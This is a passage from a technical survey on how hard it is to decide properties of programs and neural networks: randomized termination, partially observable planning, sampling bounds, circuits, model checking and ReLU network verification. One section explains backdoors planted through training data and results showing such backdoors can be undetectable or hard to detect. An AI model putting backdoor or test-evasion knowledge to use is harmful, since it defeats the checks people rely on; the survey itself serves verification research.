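    flip a coin and halt if it lands heads
```

The program reaches round x with probability 1/2^x, so each wait of 2^x steps adds one step to the expected running time. All the other steps together add only a finite amount. If Q halts on every input, there are infinitely many possible waits and the expected running time is infinite. If Q runs forever on some input, the simulation never gets past that input, so only finitely many waits are possible and the expected time is finite. Kaminski and Katoen call it counterintuitive that when Q runs forever on some input, the program built from it halts quickly on average.

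If the program takes the starting value of i as its input, its expected running time is finite on every input exactly when Q runs forever on infinitely many inputs. If Q runs forever on only finitely many inputs, we could start the program beyond the last of them, and the waits would never end. Deciding whether a program runs forever on infinitely many inputs is Pi-3-complete, and so is deciding whether a randomized program has finite expected running time on every input.

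In the table, "sum" means the sum after k steps, and every question is complete for its level.

| Question about a randomized program | Form | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Is the expected outcome greater than q? | there is a k at which the sum passes q | Sigma-1 |
| Is it less than q? | there is a margin that the sum keeps for all k | Sigma-2 |
| Is it exactly q? | neither greater nor less | Pi-2 |
| Does the program stop with probability one on x? | for every margin there is a k | Pi-2 |
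| Does it do so on every input? | for every input and margin there is a k | Pi-2 |
| Is the expected running time on x finite? | there is a bound that holds for all k | Sigma-2 |
| Is it finite on every input? | for every input there is a bound that holds for all k | Pi-3 |

Finite expected running time is a stronger requirement than almost-sure termination, yet it is in one respect easier to check on a single input. Given correct answers to the halting problem, an algorithm could confirm every case of finite expected running time, but not every case of almost-sure termination.

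### Chance combined with free choice

Many programs also depend on decisions that follow no known probabilities, such as those of a user, an attacker or an operating system that switches between tasks. *Positive Almost-Sure Termination* (Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana, 2023) studies programs with both coin flips and free choices between two options. A strategy determines every choice, possibly based on earlier coin flips, and the program must meet its requirement under every strategy.

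Almost-sure termination remains Pi-2-complete. Finite expected running time splits into two requirements, which this program, a simplified version of one of their examples, separates:

```
n = 0
while the user chooses "continue":
    flip a coin and halt if it lands heads
    add 1 to n
wait for 4^n steps, then halt
```

If the user continues n times and then stops, the program reaches the wait with probability 1/2^n, so the wait adds 2^n steps to the expected running time. If the user never stops, the program halts after two flips on average. The expected running time is therefore finite under every strategy, but no single bound covers all strategies.

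Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana showed that deciding whether a single bound exists is Sigma-2-complete. The weaker requirement, that the expected time is finite under each strategy separately, is much harder to decide. That problem is complete for Pi-1-1, a level whose questions begin with "for every infinite sequence of numbers" instead of "for every number". Pi-1-1 lies above the whole arithmetical hierarchy, so correct answers to all the questions on any one level of that hierarchy would not be enough to decide the problem.

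In the proof, the choices trace a path through a tree in which a point can have infinitely many branches. Each move along the path adds at least one step to the expected running time, so an endless path makes the total infinite. The program therefore has a finite expected running time under every strategy exactly when the tree has no endless path. Logicians already knew that deciding whether such a tree has no endless path is Pi-1-1-complete.

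This also limits a common method of proving that a program halts quickly, which assigns each state a non-negative number that falls by at least 1 per step on average. In the example above, the starting number would have to be at least 2^n for every n, so no finite number is large enough. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana's method instead uses infinite ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers.

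### Proofs for particular programs

Even when no algorithm can decide a question for all programs, each individual case may still have a proof. *Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination* (Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana, 2024) gave the first proof rules for almost-sure termination shown to cover every program that terminates almost surely. Finding such rules had been an open problem for about 40 years.

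One rule for proving termination requires two quantities that depend on the program's state. The first must never rise on average. The second measures the distance to termination and is used to show that, from every reachable state, some sequence of coin flips leads to a halt. Further conditions ensure that, for any fixed limit, the program almost surely either halts or reaches a state where the first quantity exceeds that limit.

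For the random walk, the position serves as both quantities. Steps up and down are equally likely, so the position doesn't rise on average. A walk from 1 therefore reaches a high position N before 0 with probability at most 1/N. While the walk is below N, its chance of going straight down to 0 is always at least 1/2^N, so with probability 1 it eventually stops or reaches N. The probability of never stopping is thus at most 1/N for every N, so it is zero.

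The result doesn't contradict Kaminski and Katoen, because the rule turns termination into statements of arithmetic, and no algorithm can confirm every true statement of arithmetic. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana also give rules for bounding the probability of termination. To show that a program terminates with probability at most p, one finds a set of states that contains no halting state and that the program leaves with probability at most p. With harm in place of termination, the same kind of argument can prove that a particular program causes harm with probability at most p.

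For some restricted kinds of randomized program, an algorithm can decide whether the expected running time is finite. Meyer and Giesl (2025), in *Deciding Termination of Simple Randomized Loops*, considered programs with a single loop. Each iteration applies one of two linear updates to the variables, chosen by flipping a biased coin, and the loop continues while certain linear conditions hold. If the updates give the same result in either order and meet a further algebraic condition, an algorithm can decide whether the expected running time is finite on every input. Because order doesn't matter, the algorithm needs to consider only how often each update occurs, not all 2^k possible sequences of k updates. When the answer is no, it also finds an input with an infinite expected running time.

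Dal Lago, Fiorillo and Pistone (2026) proved in *On Higher-Order Probabilistic Verification via the Weighted Relational Model of Linear Logic* that almost-sure termination is decidable for a class of programs whose functions can take other functions as arguments. Programs in this class are limited in how often they may use an argument. With this limit, the termination problem reduces to solving polynomial equations, as it did for the random walk.

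### Plans for an agent that cannot see the state

All the undecidability results above involve programs with unlimited memory. When the environment is uncertain and partly hidden, a question can be undecidable even with only finitely many states.

A probabilistic automaton has a finite set of states and reads a word one symbol at a time. The current state and the symbol determine the probabilities of the next state. The automaton accepts the word if it finishes in an accepting state. Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda proved in 1969 that no algorithm can decide, for every such automaton, whether it accepts some word with probability above one half. In *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, Rote (2024) presents their proof and two others, and shows that the problem is undecidable even for one fixed automaton with 11 states, when only the probabilities of the starting states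 vary.

The most intuitive of the three proofs, which Anne Condon and Richard Lipton published in 1989, starts from a machine with two counters. Such a machine can compute anything a Turing machine can, so no algorithm can decide whether a given one halts. The proof builds an automaton that reads a supposed record of the machine halting and tests whether the record is genuine. The difficult part is checking each counter's value from one step to the next, because the counters can grow without limit while the automaton has only finitely many states.

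The automaton compares two counter values, i and j, by flipping four coins as it reads them. It flips the red coin 2i times, the orange coin 2j times, and the blue and green coins i + j times each. It only has to remember which coins have landed heads every time. If i = j, all four coins are equally likely to do so. If i is smaller than j, the red coin is flipped fewer times than the blue and green ones, so it is more likely to land heads every time. With i = 10 and j = 22, that probability is 1/2^20 for red and 1/2^32 for each of blue and green. The automaton also tracks i − j modulo 12, so it always detects a difference smaller than 12.

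The comparisons in a single copy of the machine's record very rarely all favour the same answer, so the word has to repeat the record many times. The automaton tests each copy and accepts as soon as all comparisons in one copy favour "equal". It rejects if it first finds ten copies in which they all favour "different". If the machine halts, some word has an acceptance probability above 99%, but if it never halts, no word's exceeds 1%. Therefore, no algorithm can estimate the highest acceptance probability, even roughly.

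An automaton of this kind is also a planning problem, in which the word is a plan, the symbols are actions and acceptance means success. The agent carries out the whole plan without observing anything. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, used this connection to prove that no algorithm can decide, for every such problem, whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. The result extends to partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which the agent receives observations that may be incomplete or unreliable guides to the state. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, state that, as a consequence, no algorithm can approximate the best probability of reaching a goal, even to within 1/3.

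If the agent always sees the state, an algorithm can compute this probability in polynomial time. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) explains intuitively why the problem is harder when the agent can't see the state. The agent then has to act on a probability for each possible state. There are finitely many states but infinitely many ways to assign these probabilities, and the agent may have to search through infinitely many plans.

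The plans in Condon and Lipton's proof are also extremely long. Rote estimates that the plan for a counter machine that halts after m steps needs about 5 × 4^(m²) copies of the machine's record, or roughly 8 × 10^60 for ten steps. The problem is decidable if the number of actions has a fixed limit, but it can still be very slow to solve.

| Question about an agent that can't fully see the state | Can an algorithm answer it? |
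|---|---|
| What is the best chance of success within a fixed number of steps? | yes |
| Can some strategy reach the goal with probability one? | yes |
| Can strategies get arbitrarily close to probability one? | no |
| What is the best chance of ever reaching the goal, to within 1/3? | no |
| What is the best chance of avoiding bad states forever, to any precision? | yes |

The second and third rows differ in problems such as the Tiger problem, a standard benchmark. An agent must choose between two doors, one of which hides a tiger, and can listen for as long as it likes before opening one. Suppose that each sound points to the correct door with probability 85%. An agent that listens until one door is ahead by three sounds will choose correctly about 99.5% of the time. Waiting for a larger lead brings this closer to 100% without ever reaching it.

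*What is known about the Value 1 Problem for Probabilistic Automata?* (2014) classifies the third question, for automata, as Sigma-2. But the question has the form "for every margin there is a word", so it belongs to Pi-2 and its negation belongs to Sigma-2.

Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues proved the result in the last row in *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (2020). If the goal in the fourth row is a harmful state, the two rows together mean that an algorithm can estimate how safe the most careful strategy would be, but not how likely the most harmful strategy is to succeed. Trying longer and longer plans gives better and better lower bounds on that second probability, but no algorithm can always supply upper bounds that get arbitrarily close to it.

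More information about the state makes the hard questions solvable. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing POMDPs*, assume that each time the environment enters a state, the agent has some chance of learning exactly which state it is. An exponential-time algorithm can then answer all the questions about reaching a goal. Fijalkow and colleagues instead assume that an agent which knows the current state can always work out the next one from its action and observation. The Tiger problem meets this condition, because the tiger doesn't move while the agent listens. Under this condition, their algorithm can approximate the best probability of reaching a goal to any precision, but it takes triply exponential time.

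### What sampling can establish

Running a randomized program many times can't confirm every true upper bound on the probability of harm. If a sampling procedure always stopped and was right about each program with probability at least 2/3, the deterministic checker D could replace it and decide an undecidable question. Sampling can still give a useful bound on what happens within a fixed number of steps.

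Suppose a program completes 3,000 independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the probability of this would be 0.999^3000, or just under 5%, and for higher failure rates it would be lower. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. This means that a program with a failure rate of 0.1% or more would pass this test less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.1%.

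If a program runs n times without a failure, the upper bound on its probability of failure is about 3/n at 95% confidence. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. One failure in 3,000 runs raises the bound from about 0.1% to about 0.16%.

The number of sampled runs needed doesn't depend on the program's size or complexity. For runs of s steps, an algorithm could compute the exact failure rate on a given input by trying all 2^s strings of s coin flips, but this is infeasible even for a few hundred flips. Sampling gives a bound instead, which is good enough for many purposes.

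The bound holds only for inputs drawn the same way as in the test. Suppose a program always fails on one particular input, which the test selects with probability 0.01% on each run. The probability that all 3,000 runs miss this input is 74%. The bound of 0.1% is still correct for the test's distribution, but a user who chooses that input will see the program fail every time.

It also holds only for the length of the runs. If each test run lasts 10,000 steps, a program that first does harm at step 10,001 will pass every time. For the random walk, about 24 of 3,000 runs would still be going after 10,000 steps, and we would not learn how they end.

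A bound on how often failures occur doesn't limit the average damage. In Kaminski and Katoen's program for upper bounds, suppose that Q halts on input 0 after exactly 40 steps. Input 0 then adds 1/2 to the expected value of v, because v is set to about two trillion with probability 1/2^42. A billion test runs would miss this value with probability 99.98%.

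## Programs with limited time, memory or inputs

Most of the undecidability proofs so far use programs with unlimited memory that can run forever. Limiting time or memory makes many undecidable questions decidable. People therefore often object that Rice's theorem doesn't apply to real computers, which have finite memory and are eventually switched off. They are right about decidability, but the algorithms that decide these questions can take far too long to be useful. Some other restrictions, such as allowing only programs that always halt, leave many questions undecidable.

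### A time limit

The gatekeeper's safety rule forbids a program from performing a certain act when started on input 0. If the rule covers only the first T steps, we can decide whether a program obeys it by running the program for T steps. Under the same limit, the confidentiality rule takes two runs, one for each value of the secret bit, and the response rule takes N runs if we require answers only on the first N inputs.

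The limited rules differ from the original ones. A program that first performs the act at step T + 1 obeys the limited safety rule but breaks the original. A program that publishes the same endless sequence for both secrets, but at different speeds, obeys the original confidentiality rule. It can still break the limited one, because one run may have published more than the other when time runs out.

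A checker might hope to save time by reading the program instead of running it. Pérez-Acle's Theorem 3 shows that this can't work for every program. Let D be a checker that takes any program and any limit T, always stops, and correctly determines whether the program performs the act within T steps. By the recursion theorem, we can write a program that runs D on its own text:

```
d, on input 0:
    run D on program d with the limit T
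    if the result is "acts in time", stop
    if the result is "does not act in time", perform the forbidden act
```

D can't return "acts in time", because d would then stop without acting. So D returns "does not act in time", and d performs the act. Since D is correct, d must act after step T. Before acting, d does almost nothing except run D, so D needs about T steps to return its answer on d.

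The text of d consists of D, a few fixed instructions and the number T. Only T changes with the limit, and writing it in binary takes about log₂ T bits, or about 20 for a million steps and 40 for a trillion. Each extra bit roughly doubles the time D needs. Therefore, no always-correct checker can run in time polynomial in the length of the program and the number of digits in T.

Running D inside another program may take longer than running it directly. On random-access machines, a model close to ordinary computers, the overhead is a constant factor c, so D needs at least about T/c steps. If the overhead were quadratic, the argument would give a lower bound of only about √T steps.

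By Corollary 4.2, checking a program in advance can't be much faster in the worst case than running it in a sandbox that blocks the forbidden act. Both take about T steps. A checker that is faster on every program must abstain or make a mistake on some of them.

Certificates may not help either. We can show that a program acts in time by giving the step at which it acts, but checking this takes up to T steps. NP is the class of problems whose yes cases all have short certificates that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Pérez-Acle points out that if every program that acts in time had such a certificate, NP would contain every problem solvable in exponential time. Whether NP contains all these problems is an open question.

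### A memory limit

With limited memory, even the original safety rule becomes decidable. If m bits are enough to record a program's configuration, including its current place in the text, there are at most 2^m configurations. After 2^m steps, the program has been through 2^m + 1 configurations, counting the first, so at least one has repeated. The program then repeats the same cycle forever, so if it hasn't performed the act by then, it never will.

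For m = 3, we can number the configurations from 0 to 7. Suppose a program starts at 1 and, at each step, multiplies by 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 8. It performs the act if it reaches 5. It goes from 1 to 3 and back to 1, so two steps are enough to show that it never performs the act. Another program starts at 0, adds 1 at each step and performs the act at 7. It reaches 7 after seven steps, so a six-step test would miss the act.

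The number of steps soon becomes impractical, even at a billion steps per second:

| Bits of memory (m) | Configurations (2^m) | Time to run through them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | a microsecond |
| 30 | about a billion | a second |
| 64 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 years |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

Corollary 4.1 applies Theorem 3 with T = 2^m. The length of d's text is then proportional to m, and an always-correct checker needs about 2^m steps to judge d. But d has to run the checker, which may take more than m bits of memory, so d may not fit on the m-bit machine. The corollary therefore gives a lower bound on the time needed to decide whether a program acts within 2^m steps, but it doesn't show that judging only the programs that fit on the machine takes 2^m steps.

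The corollary's second part does apply to programs that fit in m bits of memory. A checker that is right about all of them needs more than m − c bits, where c is an overhead that depends on the length of the checker's text. If it needed less, a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite would also fit in m bits, and the checker would be wrong about it. Roughly 2m bits are enough, m to simulate the program and m to count its steps.

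Limiting the length of programs is less useful. There are only finitely many programs of at most k bits, so a finite table of the right answers exists. But no algorithm can compute this table for every k. If one could, we could decide the property for any program by computing the table for its length and looking the program up.

### Programs that always halt

Another restriction, which Melo and colleagues have proposed for AI systems, is to allow only programs that always halt. One language that guarantees this has only "repeat k times" loops, with k fixed before the loop starts. Its programs compute the primitive recursive functions, which include almost everything people compute in practice.

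Rice's theorem fails for a language whose programs always halt, because we can decide whether a program outputs 7 on input 3 by running it. But "outputs 0 on every input" is still undecidable if the language has "repeat n times" loops, by Rice's argument about programs that always halt. Given a program p in a general-purpose language and an input x, we can write a program in the restricted language that takes an input n, simulates the first n steps of p on x, and outputs 1 if p has halted and 0 otherwise. This program outputs 0 on every input exactly when p runs forever on x, so deciding the property would solve the halting problem.

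Guaranteed halting does make this question easier in one sense. For programs in general, "outputs 0 on every input" is a Pi-2 question, because for every input there must be a step by which the program has output 0. If the program always halts, the second quantifier is unnecessary and the question is only Pi-1. Matos studied such changes of level in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (2016). Some questions stay at the same level, such as "outputs 0 on infinitely many inputs", which is Pi-2-complete with or without the guarantee.

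Hoyrup (2016), in *The Decidable Properties of Subrecursive Functions*, determined exactly which properties are decidable in languages of this kind. All of them are combinations of two basic kinds of property:

- The program gives particular outputs on finitely many inputs.
- Every finite part of the program's output can be compressed to some extent.

We can make the second kind precise by listing the language's programs as g0, g1, g2 and so on. A finite sequence of outputs is compressible if a program with a low number produces it. One such property is that, for every n, some program numbered n + 10 or lower gives the same first n outputs as the given program.

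We can decide this condition from the program's text, even though it covers infinitely many values of n. Suppose the given program is g1000. For n ≥ 990, g1000 itself is one of the permitted programs, so the condition holds. For each smaller n, we run programs g0 to g(n+10) on the first n inputs and compare their outputs with those of g1000. This always finishes, because every program in the language halts.

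Running the program without reading its text could never confirm the property. Whatever its first n outputs are, the programs numbered n + 11 or lower give only finitely many values for the next output, and the given program might output a different one. Having the text makes more properties decidable in a language where every program halts, although the Kreisel–Lacombe–Shoenfield–Tseitin theorem implies that it does not for total programs in general.

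As in Hoyrup and Rojas's result about programs in general, the program's text adds only an upper bound on its number to the information in its outputs. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* gives a short proof. Suppose a procedure can confirm some property from a program's text, but we have only the program's outputs and an upper bound k on its number. We run the procedure on g0 to gk while comparing their outputs with the ones we have. We confirm the property once the procedure has confirmed every candidate whose outputs still match. If the program has the property, this eventually happens. If it lacks the property, the procedure never confirms it and its outputs always match, so we never confirm the property.

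### Boolean circuits

When a program always halts and has only finitely many possible inputs, we can find its complete behaviour by running it on every input. The standard example is a Boolean circuit, which takes n input bits, passes them through AND, OR and NOT gates, and outputs one bit. Its behaviour is a table with 2^n entries, so the practical question is whether we can avoid computing the whole table.

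*A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (2011) considers whether a circuit outputs 1 on at least one input. If we can run the circuit but not see its design, we may have to try all 2^n settings of its n input bits. If we can see the design, the question is the Circuit Satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would therefore give one for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP. Most researchers believe the problem takes exponential time even when we can see the design.

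Some nontrivial semantic properties of circuits are easy to decide. For example, a single evaluation determines whether a circuit outputs 1 when all input bits are 0. Borchert and Stephan (1996), in *Looking for an Analogue of Rice's Theorem in Complexity Theory*, therefore considered counting properties, which depend only on the number of inputs on which a circuit outputs 1, such as whether that number is exactly five or whether it is even.

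Every nontrivial counting property is UP-hard. UP is the class of NP problems for which some polynomial-time checker accepts exactly one certificate for each yes case. A polynomial-time algorithm for any nontrivial counting property would therefore give one for every problem in UP.

The proof extends a circuit C with extra input bits and gates so that it outputs 1 on exactly a more inputs than C does. There are three cases:

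1. If finitely many numbers have the property, let a be the largest of them. The extended circuit has the property exactly when C never outputs 1.
2. If finitely many numbers lack the property, let a be the largest of those. The extended circuit has the property exactly when C outputs 1 on some input.
3. If infinitely many numbers have the property and infinitely many lack it, choose an a that has it such that a + 1 lacks it. If C outputs 1 on at most one input, the extended circuit has the property exactly when C never outputs 1.

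In the first two cases, deciding the property would solve Circuit Satisfiability. The third case requires that C output 1 on at most one input, so it covers only UP. For the property "an even number", a circuit that outputs 1 on two inputs gives the same result as one that never outputs 1.

Randomness can remove this restriction. Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani showed how to add random conditions to a circuit that outputs 1 on at least one input, so that with reasonable probability exactly one such input remains. Borchert and Stephan used this method to show that, if reductions may use randomness, every nontrivial counting property is hard for either NP or coNP, the class of negations of NP problems.

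Hemaspaandra and Rothe, in *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem*, strengthened the result without using randomness. They replaced UP with the class of problems whose yes cases have at most some fixed number of certificates. They also considered a larger class, SPP. We can turn each case of an SPP problem into a circuit that outputs 1 on either k or k + 1 inputs, for a known k. The answer is yes if the number is k + 1.

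| Numbers that have the property | Example | What is proved without randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many, at least one | exactly five | coNP-hard |
| All but finitely many, at least one missing | at least one | NP-hard |
| Infinitely many, with infinitely many missing | an even number | hard for problems with a fixed maximum number of certificates |

Properties in the last row are also SPP-hard if polynomial-time algorithms can produce arbitrarily large numbers that have the property and arbitrarily large numbers that lack it. The property "an even number" meets this condition. The proof uses binary search to find a number u that lacks the property while u + 1 has it, then adds inputs on which the circuit outputs 1, so that k becomes u. Hemaspaandra and Rothe also showed that no property in the first two rows is SPP-hard unless a polynomial-time algorithm with access to answers to NP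 questions could solve every SPP problem, which they consider unlikely.

The Black-Box Hypothesis, another analogue of Rice's theorem, is the conjecture that if we can efficiently decide a property of a circuit's behaviour from the circuit itself, we can also decide it efficiently by only running the circuit, given an upper bound on its size. This resembles Hoyrup and Rojas's result about program texts, but it would be much harder to prove, because a proof would also show that P differs from NP. If P equalled NP, we could solve Circuit Satisfiability efficiently from the circuit but not by only running it, so the hypothesis would be false.

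Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues (2017) showed in *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* that certain kinds of counterexample to the hypothesis would lead to a faster algorithm for Circuit Satisfiability than any known. They conjecture that the hypothesis is false exactly when Circuit Satisfiability is easy.

All these hardness results are conditional, since nobody has proved that NP problems can't be solved quickly. For a harder problem, Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer proved an unconditional bound in *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity*. They considered a logical language for statements about whole numbers and finite sets of them. An algorithm can decide whether any statement in the language is true, but a circuit that does this for all statements of up to 610 symbols needs at least 10¹²⁵ gates. Even if each gate were the size of a proton, the circuit wouldn't fit in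 the known universe.

### Finite-state systems

A traffic-light controller or a communication protocol may run forever with a fixed amount of memory. Model checkers are programs that determine whether every possible run of such a system meets a requirement. Engineers state the requirement in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually".

No algorithm can decide whether any given robot with unlimited memory eventually answers every request, but an algorithm can decide this for finite-state systems. If a finite-state system never answers a request, it must return to a state it has already been in since the request. The system can therefore leave a request unanswered forever exactly when, after some reachable request, it can enter a loop without answering on the way or within the loop. An algorithm can search for such a loop because there are finitely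 many states.

The same idea works for every requirement in linear temporal logic, which describes individual runs. The checker builds an automaton that accepts exactly the infinite runs that break the requirement. It then combines the automaton with the system and searches for a reachable loop that produces an accepted run. For a requirement of length n, the automaton may have about 2^n states.

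In the 1980s, Prasad Sistla and Edmund Clarke proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains every problem that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and includes all of NP. The checker can stay within this memory limit by generating states as needed instead of storing them all. For a fixed requirement, the checking time grows only linearly with the size of the system, so a short requirement is usually not the main difficulty.

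The main difficulty is often the number of states. A system of 30 parts with two states each can have more than a billion states. If we describe the system by its parts, or as a program with m bits of memory, checking even that it "never performs the forbidden act" is PSPACE-complete. A proof that judging programs with m bits of memory takes about 2^m steps would therefore also prove that P differs from PSPACE, and Corollary 4.1 doesn't prove that.

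Results like Rice's theorem also exist for finite systems in which a circuit computes each state's successor. Any first-order logic question about the graph of states is hard for NP or coNP, unless the answer is the same for all but finitely many graphs. *Circuit metaconstruction in logspace for Rice-like complexity lower bounds* (2025) shows that reductions for such results need only logarithmic memory. For some questions about systems whose states can have several successors, the complexity is still unknown.

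For very small systems, exact answers are easy to compute. Pérez-Acle classified all 2,744 deterministic models with three states and found that 1,850 satisfy the safety rule, 1,452 the confidentiality rule and 392 the response rule. A simpler checker approves a model only if the forbidden act appears nowhere in it. It is sound, but it rejects safe models that contain the act only in states they never reach. It approved 71.9% of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

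### Worst cases and typical programs

Theorem 3 is about a checker's worst case, since the program d is designed to defeat one particular checker and another may classify it immediately. Pérez-Acle also ran all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a small language. Every unsafe program performed the forbidden act by step 6, so an eight-step test would have classified every program correctly. But a program in the same language can count down from k and then perform the forbidden act at step 2k + 3, so for any fixed test length, some simple program passes the test and then breaks the rule.

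*An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (Hemaspaandra and Williams, 2012) describes limits on how rarely a fast checker for an NP-hard problem can be wrong. If a polynomial-time checker errs or abstains on at most polynomially many inputs of each length, then P equals NP. The existence of a checker that makes somewhat more mistakes would also have consequences that most researchers consider very unlikely.

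These limits still allow a very low error rate. Known results don't rule out a checker that is wrong on 2^√n of the 2^n n-bit inputs. For n = 1,000, that would be about three billion mistakes among roughly 10³⁰¹ inputs.

A checker with a low error rate may also be of little use. Any NP-complete problem can be reformatted so that a question of length k must be followed by k² + 2 ones. The new problem is still NP-complete, but very few strings have the right format. A checker that always answers no is therefore wrong on at most 2^√n inputs of length n, even though it is wrong whenever the answer is yes. To explain why fast algorithms often succeed on NP-hard problems in practice, Hemaspaandra and Williams turn to models of how practical inputs differ from the worst case.

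## Neural networks: how the answer depends on the architecture

A neural network that processes its input once always halts, because it performs a fixed number of arithmetic steps. A network that takes its own output as its next input, such as a language model generating text, can run forever. What an algorithm can decide about a network depends mainly on whether the network runs in such a loop and how precisely it stores numbers.

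### Reachability and image robustness

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant and applies an activation function. A common activation function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. A network's depth is its number of layers, and its width is the number of units in its largest layer.

Many questions about neural networks are forms of reachability, the problem of deciding whether a network maps any input in a given region to an output in another given region. Both regions are defined by linear inequalities.

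Suppose a network scores each kind of road sign and gives "stop" the highest score for a photograph of a stop sign. Let the input region contain every image in which each pixel's brightness is within 1% of the original, and let the output region contain every list of scores in which "yield" scores at least as high as "stop". If the output region is reachable, a barely visible change can make the network confuse the two signs. The network is robust around this photograph if the output region is unreachable for "yield" and for every other incorrect sign.

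Robustness is a semantic property, since it depends only on the network's outputs. We can't check it by trying every image, because even if each pixel could take only three values, a photograph with 10,000 pixels would have 3^10,000 variants.

### A single pass through a ReLU network

For a ReLU network applied once, reachability is decidable because a finite formula describes the network's entire behaviour. If a unit computes the sum s, its output y satisfies "either s ≥ 0 and y = s, or s < 0 and y = 0". Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, joins these conditions for all units into one formula, whose length is proportional to the size of the network.

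An algorithm can try every combination of cases, one for each unit. Each combination, called an activation pattern, leaves only linear conditions, and linear programming determines whether they have a solution. With n units, there are at most 2^n patterns.

The network ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) computes the distance between x and ½. We can check whether any x from 0 to 1 gives an output of at least 0.6 by considering which units are active. If only the first is active, the output is x − ½, so x would have to be at least 1.1. If only the second is active, the output is ½ − x, so x would have to be at most −0.1. In the remaining activation patterns, x is ½ and the output is 0. Therefore, no x from 0 to 1 gives an output of at least 0.6.

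Guy Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that reachability for ReLU networks is NP-complete. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, credit the proof to a 2021 paper by Sälzer and Lange. The problem is in NP because an activation pattern can serve as a certificate. To show that it is NP-hard, the proof turns a logical formula into a network with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable:

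- "Not a" becomes 1 − a.
- "At least one of three" becomes ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), where s is the sum of the three values.
- "All n clauses" becomes ReLU(t − (n − 1)), where t is the sum of the n clause values.

An input of ½ is neither true nor false, so the network also needs a check on each variable. The expression ½ − ReLU(x − ½) − ReLU(½ − x) is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. If the output region requires 0 for every check and 1 for the whole formula, some input reaches that region exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. Robustness means no counterexample exists, so deciding it is coNP-complete.

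Making a network narrow is known to make verification easier only at width 1. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) considers networks of any depth that take a single number between 0 and 1. Verification takes polynomial time at width 1, because the output can only rise or only fall as the input increases, but it is already NP-complete at width 4. Widths 2 and 3 are open.

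### Security properties

Wurm uses the formula for a network to classify other questions by their quantifiers, as the arithmetical hierarchy does for undecidable questions. The counterpart here is the polynomial hierarchy, in which all the quantified objects have short descriptions. NP and coNP form its first level, and the second includes Sigma-2-P, whose questions have the form "there is an a such that for all b".

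| Property of a ReLU network | Form | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| A private part of the input never affects the output | for all inputs | coNP-complete |
| Raising a certain input never lowers the output | for all inputs | coNP-complete |
| Changing a protected attribute, such as sex, never changes the decision | for all inputs | coNP-complete |
| The network has a backdoor | there is a trigger that works for all inputs | Sigma-2-P-complete |
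| A fault in the weights can cause an unsafe output | there are a fault and an input | complete for the existential theory of the reals |

A backdoor is a weakness that an attacker plants through the training data. A small pattern, the trigger, makes the network give the attacker's chosen answer whatever else the input contains. For triggers built from a finite set of values, Wurm's result implies that a polynomial number of robustness checks can't detect every backdoor unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to finitely many levels. Most researchers consider such a collapse unlikely.

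Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown, under standard cryptographic assumptions, how to plant a backdoor that no efficient detector can find. Wurm points out that neither result implies the other. Goldwasser's team constructed particular backdoored networks, while Wurm's theorem concerns the worst case of the general detection problem and needs no cryptographic assumptions.

The last row of the table differs because the weights are unknown. A unit multiplies its weights by its inputs, so the formula contains products of unknowns and is no longer linear. The existential theory of the reals is the class of problems that amount to asking whether polynomial equations and inequalities have a real solution. These problems are decidable, but the class contains all of NP and may be larger. Wurm proved the result even for networks without nonlinear units, for which the previously studied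 verification problems can be solved in polynomial time.

This classification assumes that a faulty weight can take any value in an interval. If the fault flips bits in memory, each weight has only finitely many possible values. A certificate can then list the faulty weights along with the activation pattern, so the question is again in NP.

### Storing a Turing machine's tape in a network

When a network steers a vehicle, its output affects where the vehicle goes and therefore what the network's next input is. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, studied a simple loop in which a ReLU network takes four numbers between 0 and 1 and returns four such numbers, which become its next input. They proved that for every Turing machine, some network of this kind with width 4 simulates the machine exactly when applied repeatedly. The number of repetitions is proportional to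 the number of steps the machine takes.

The network has a fixed size, so it has to store the tape in the digits of its numbers. Suppose the tape contains only 0s and 1s (a machine with more symbols can write each one as a group of bits). Treating the tape as a binary fraction fails for two reasons. Different tapes can give the same number, since 0.0111... and 0.1000... both equal ½. Reading the first digit also requires a function that jumps at ½, and ReLU networks compute only continuous functions.

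Bournez and colleagues instead use base 4 and only the digits 1 and 3, an idea that goes back to work by Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag in 1991. A 0 on the tape becomes the digit 1, and a 1 becomes the digit 3. The word 01 therefore has the digits 1 and 3, and its code is

1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16.

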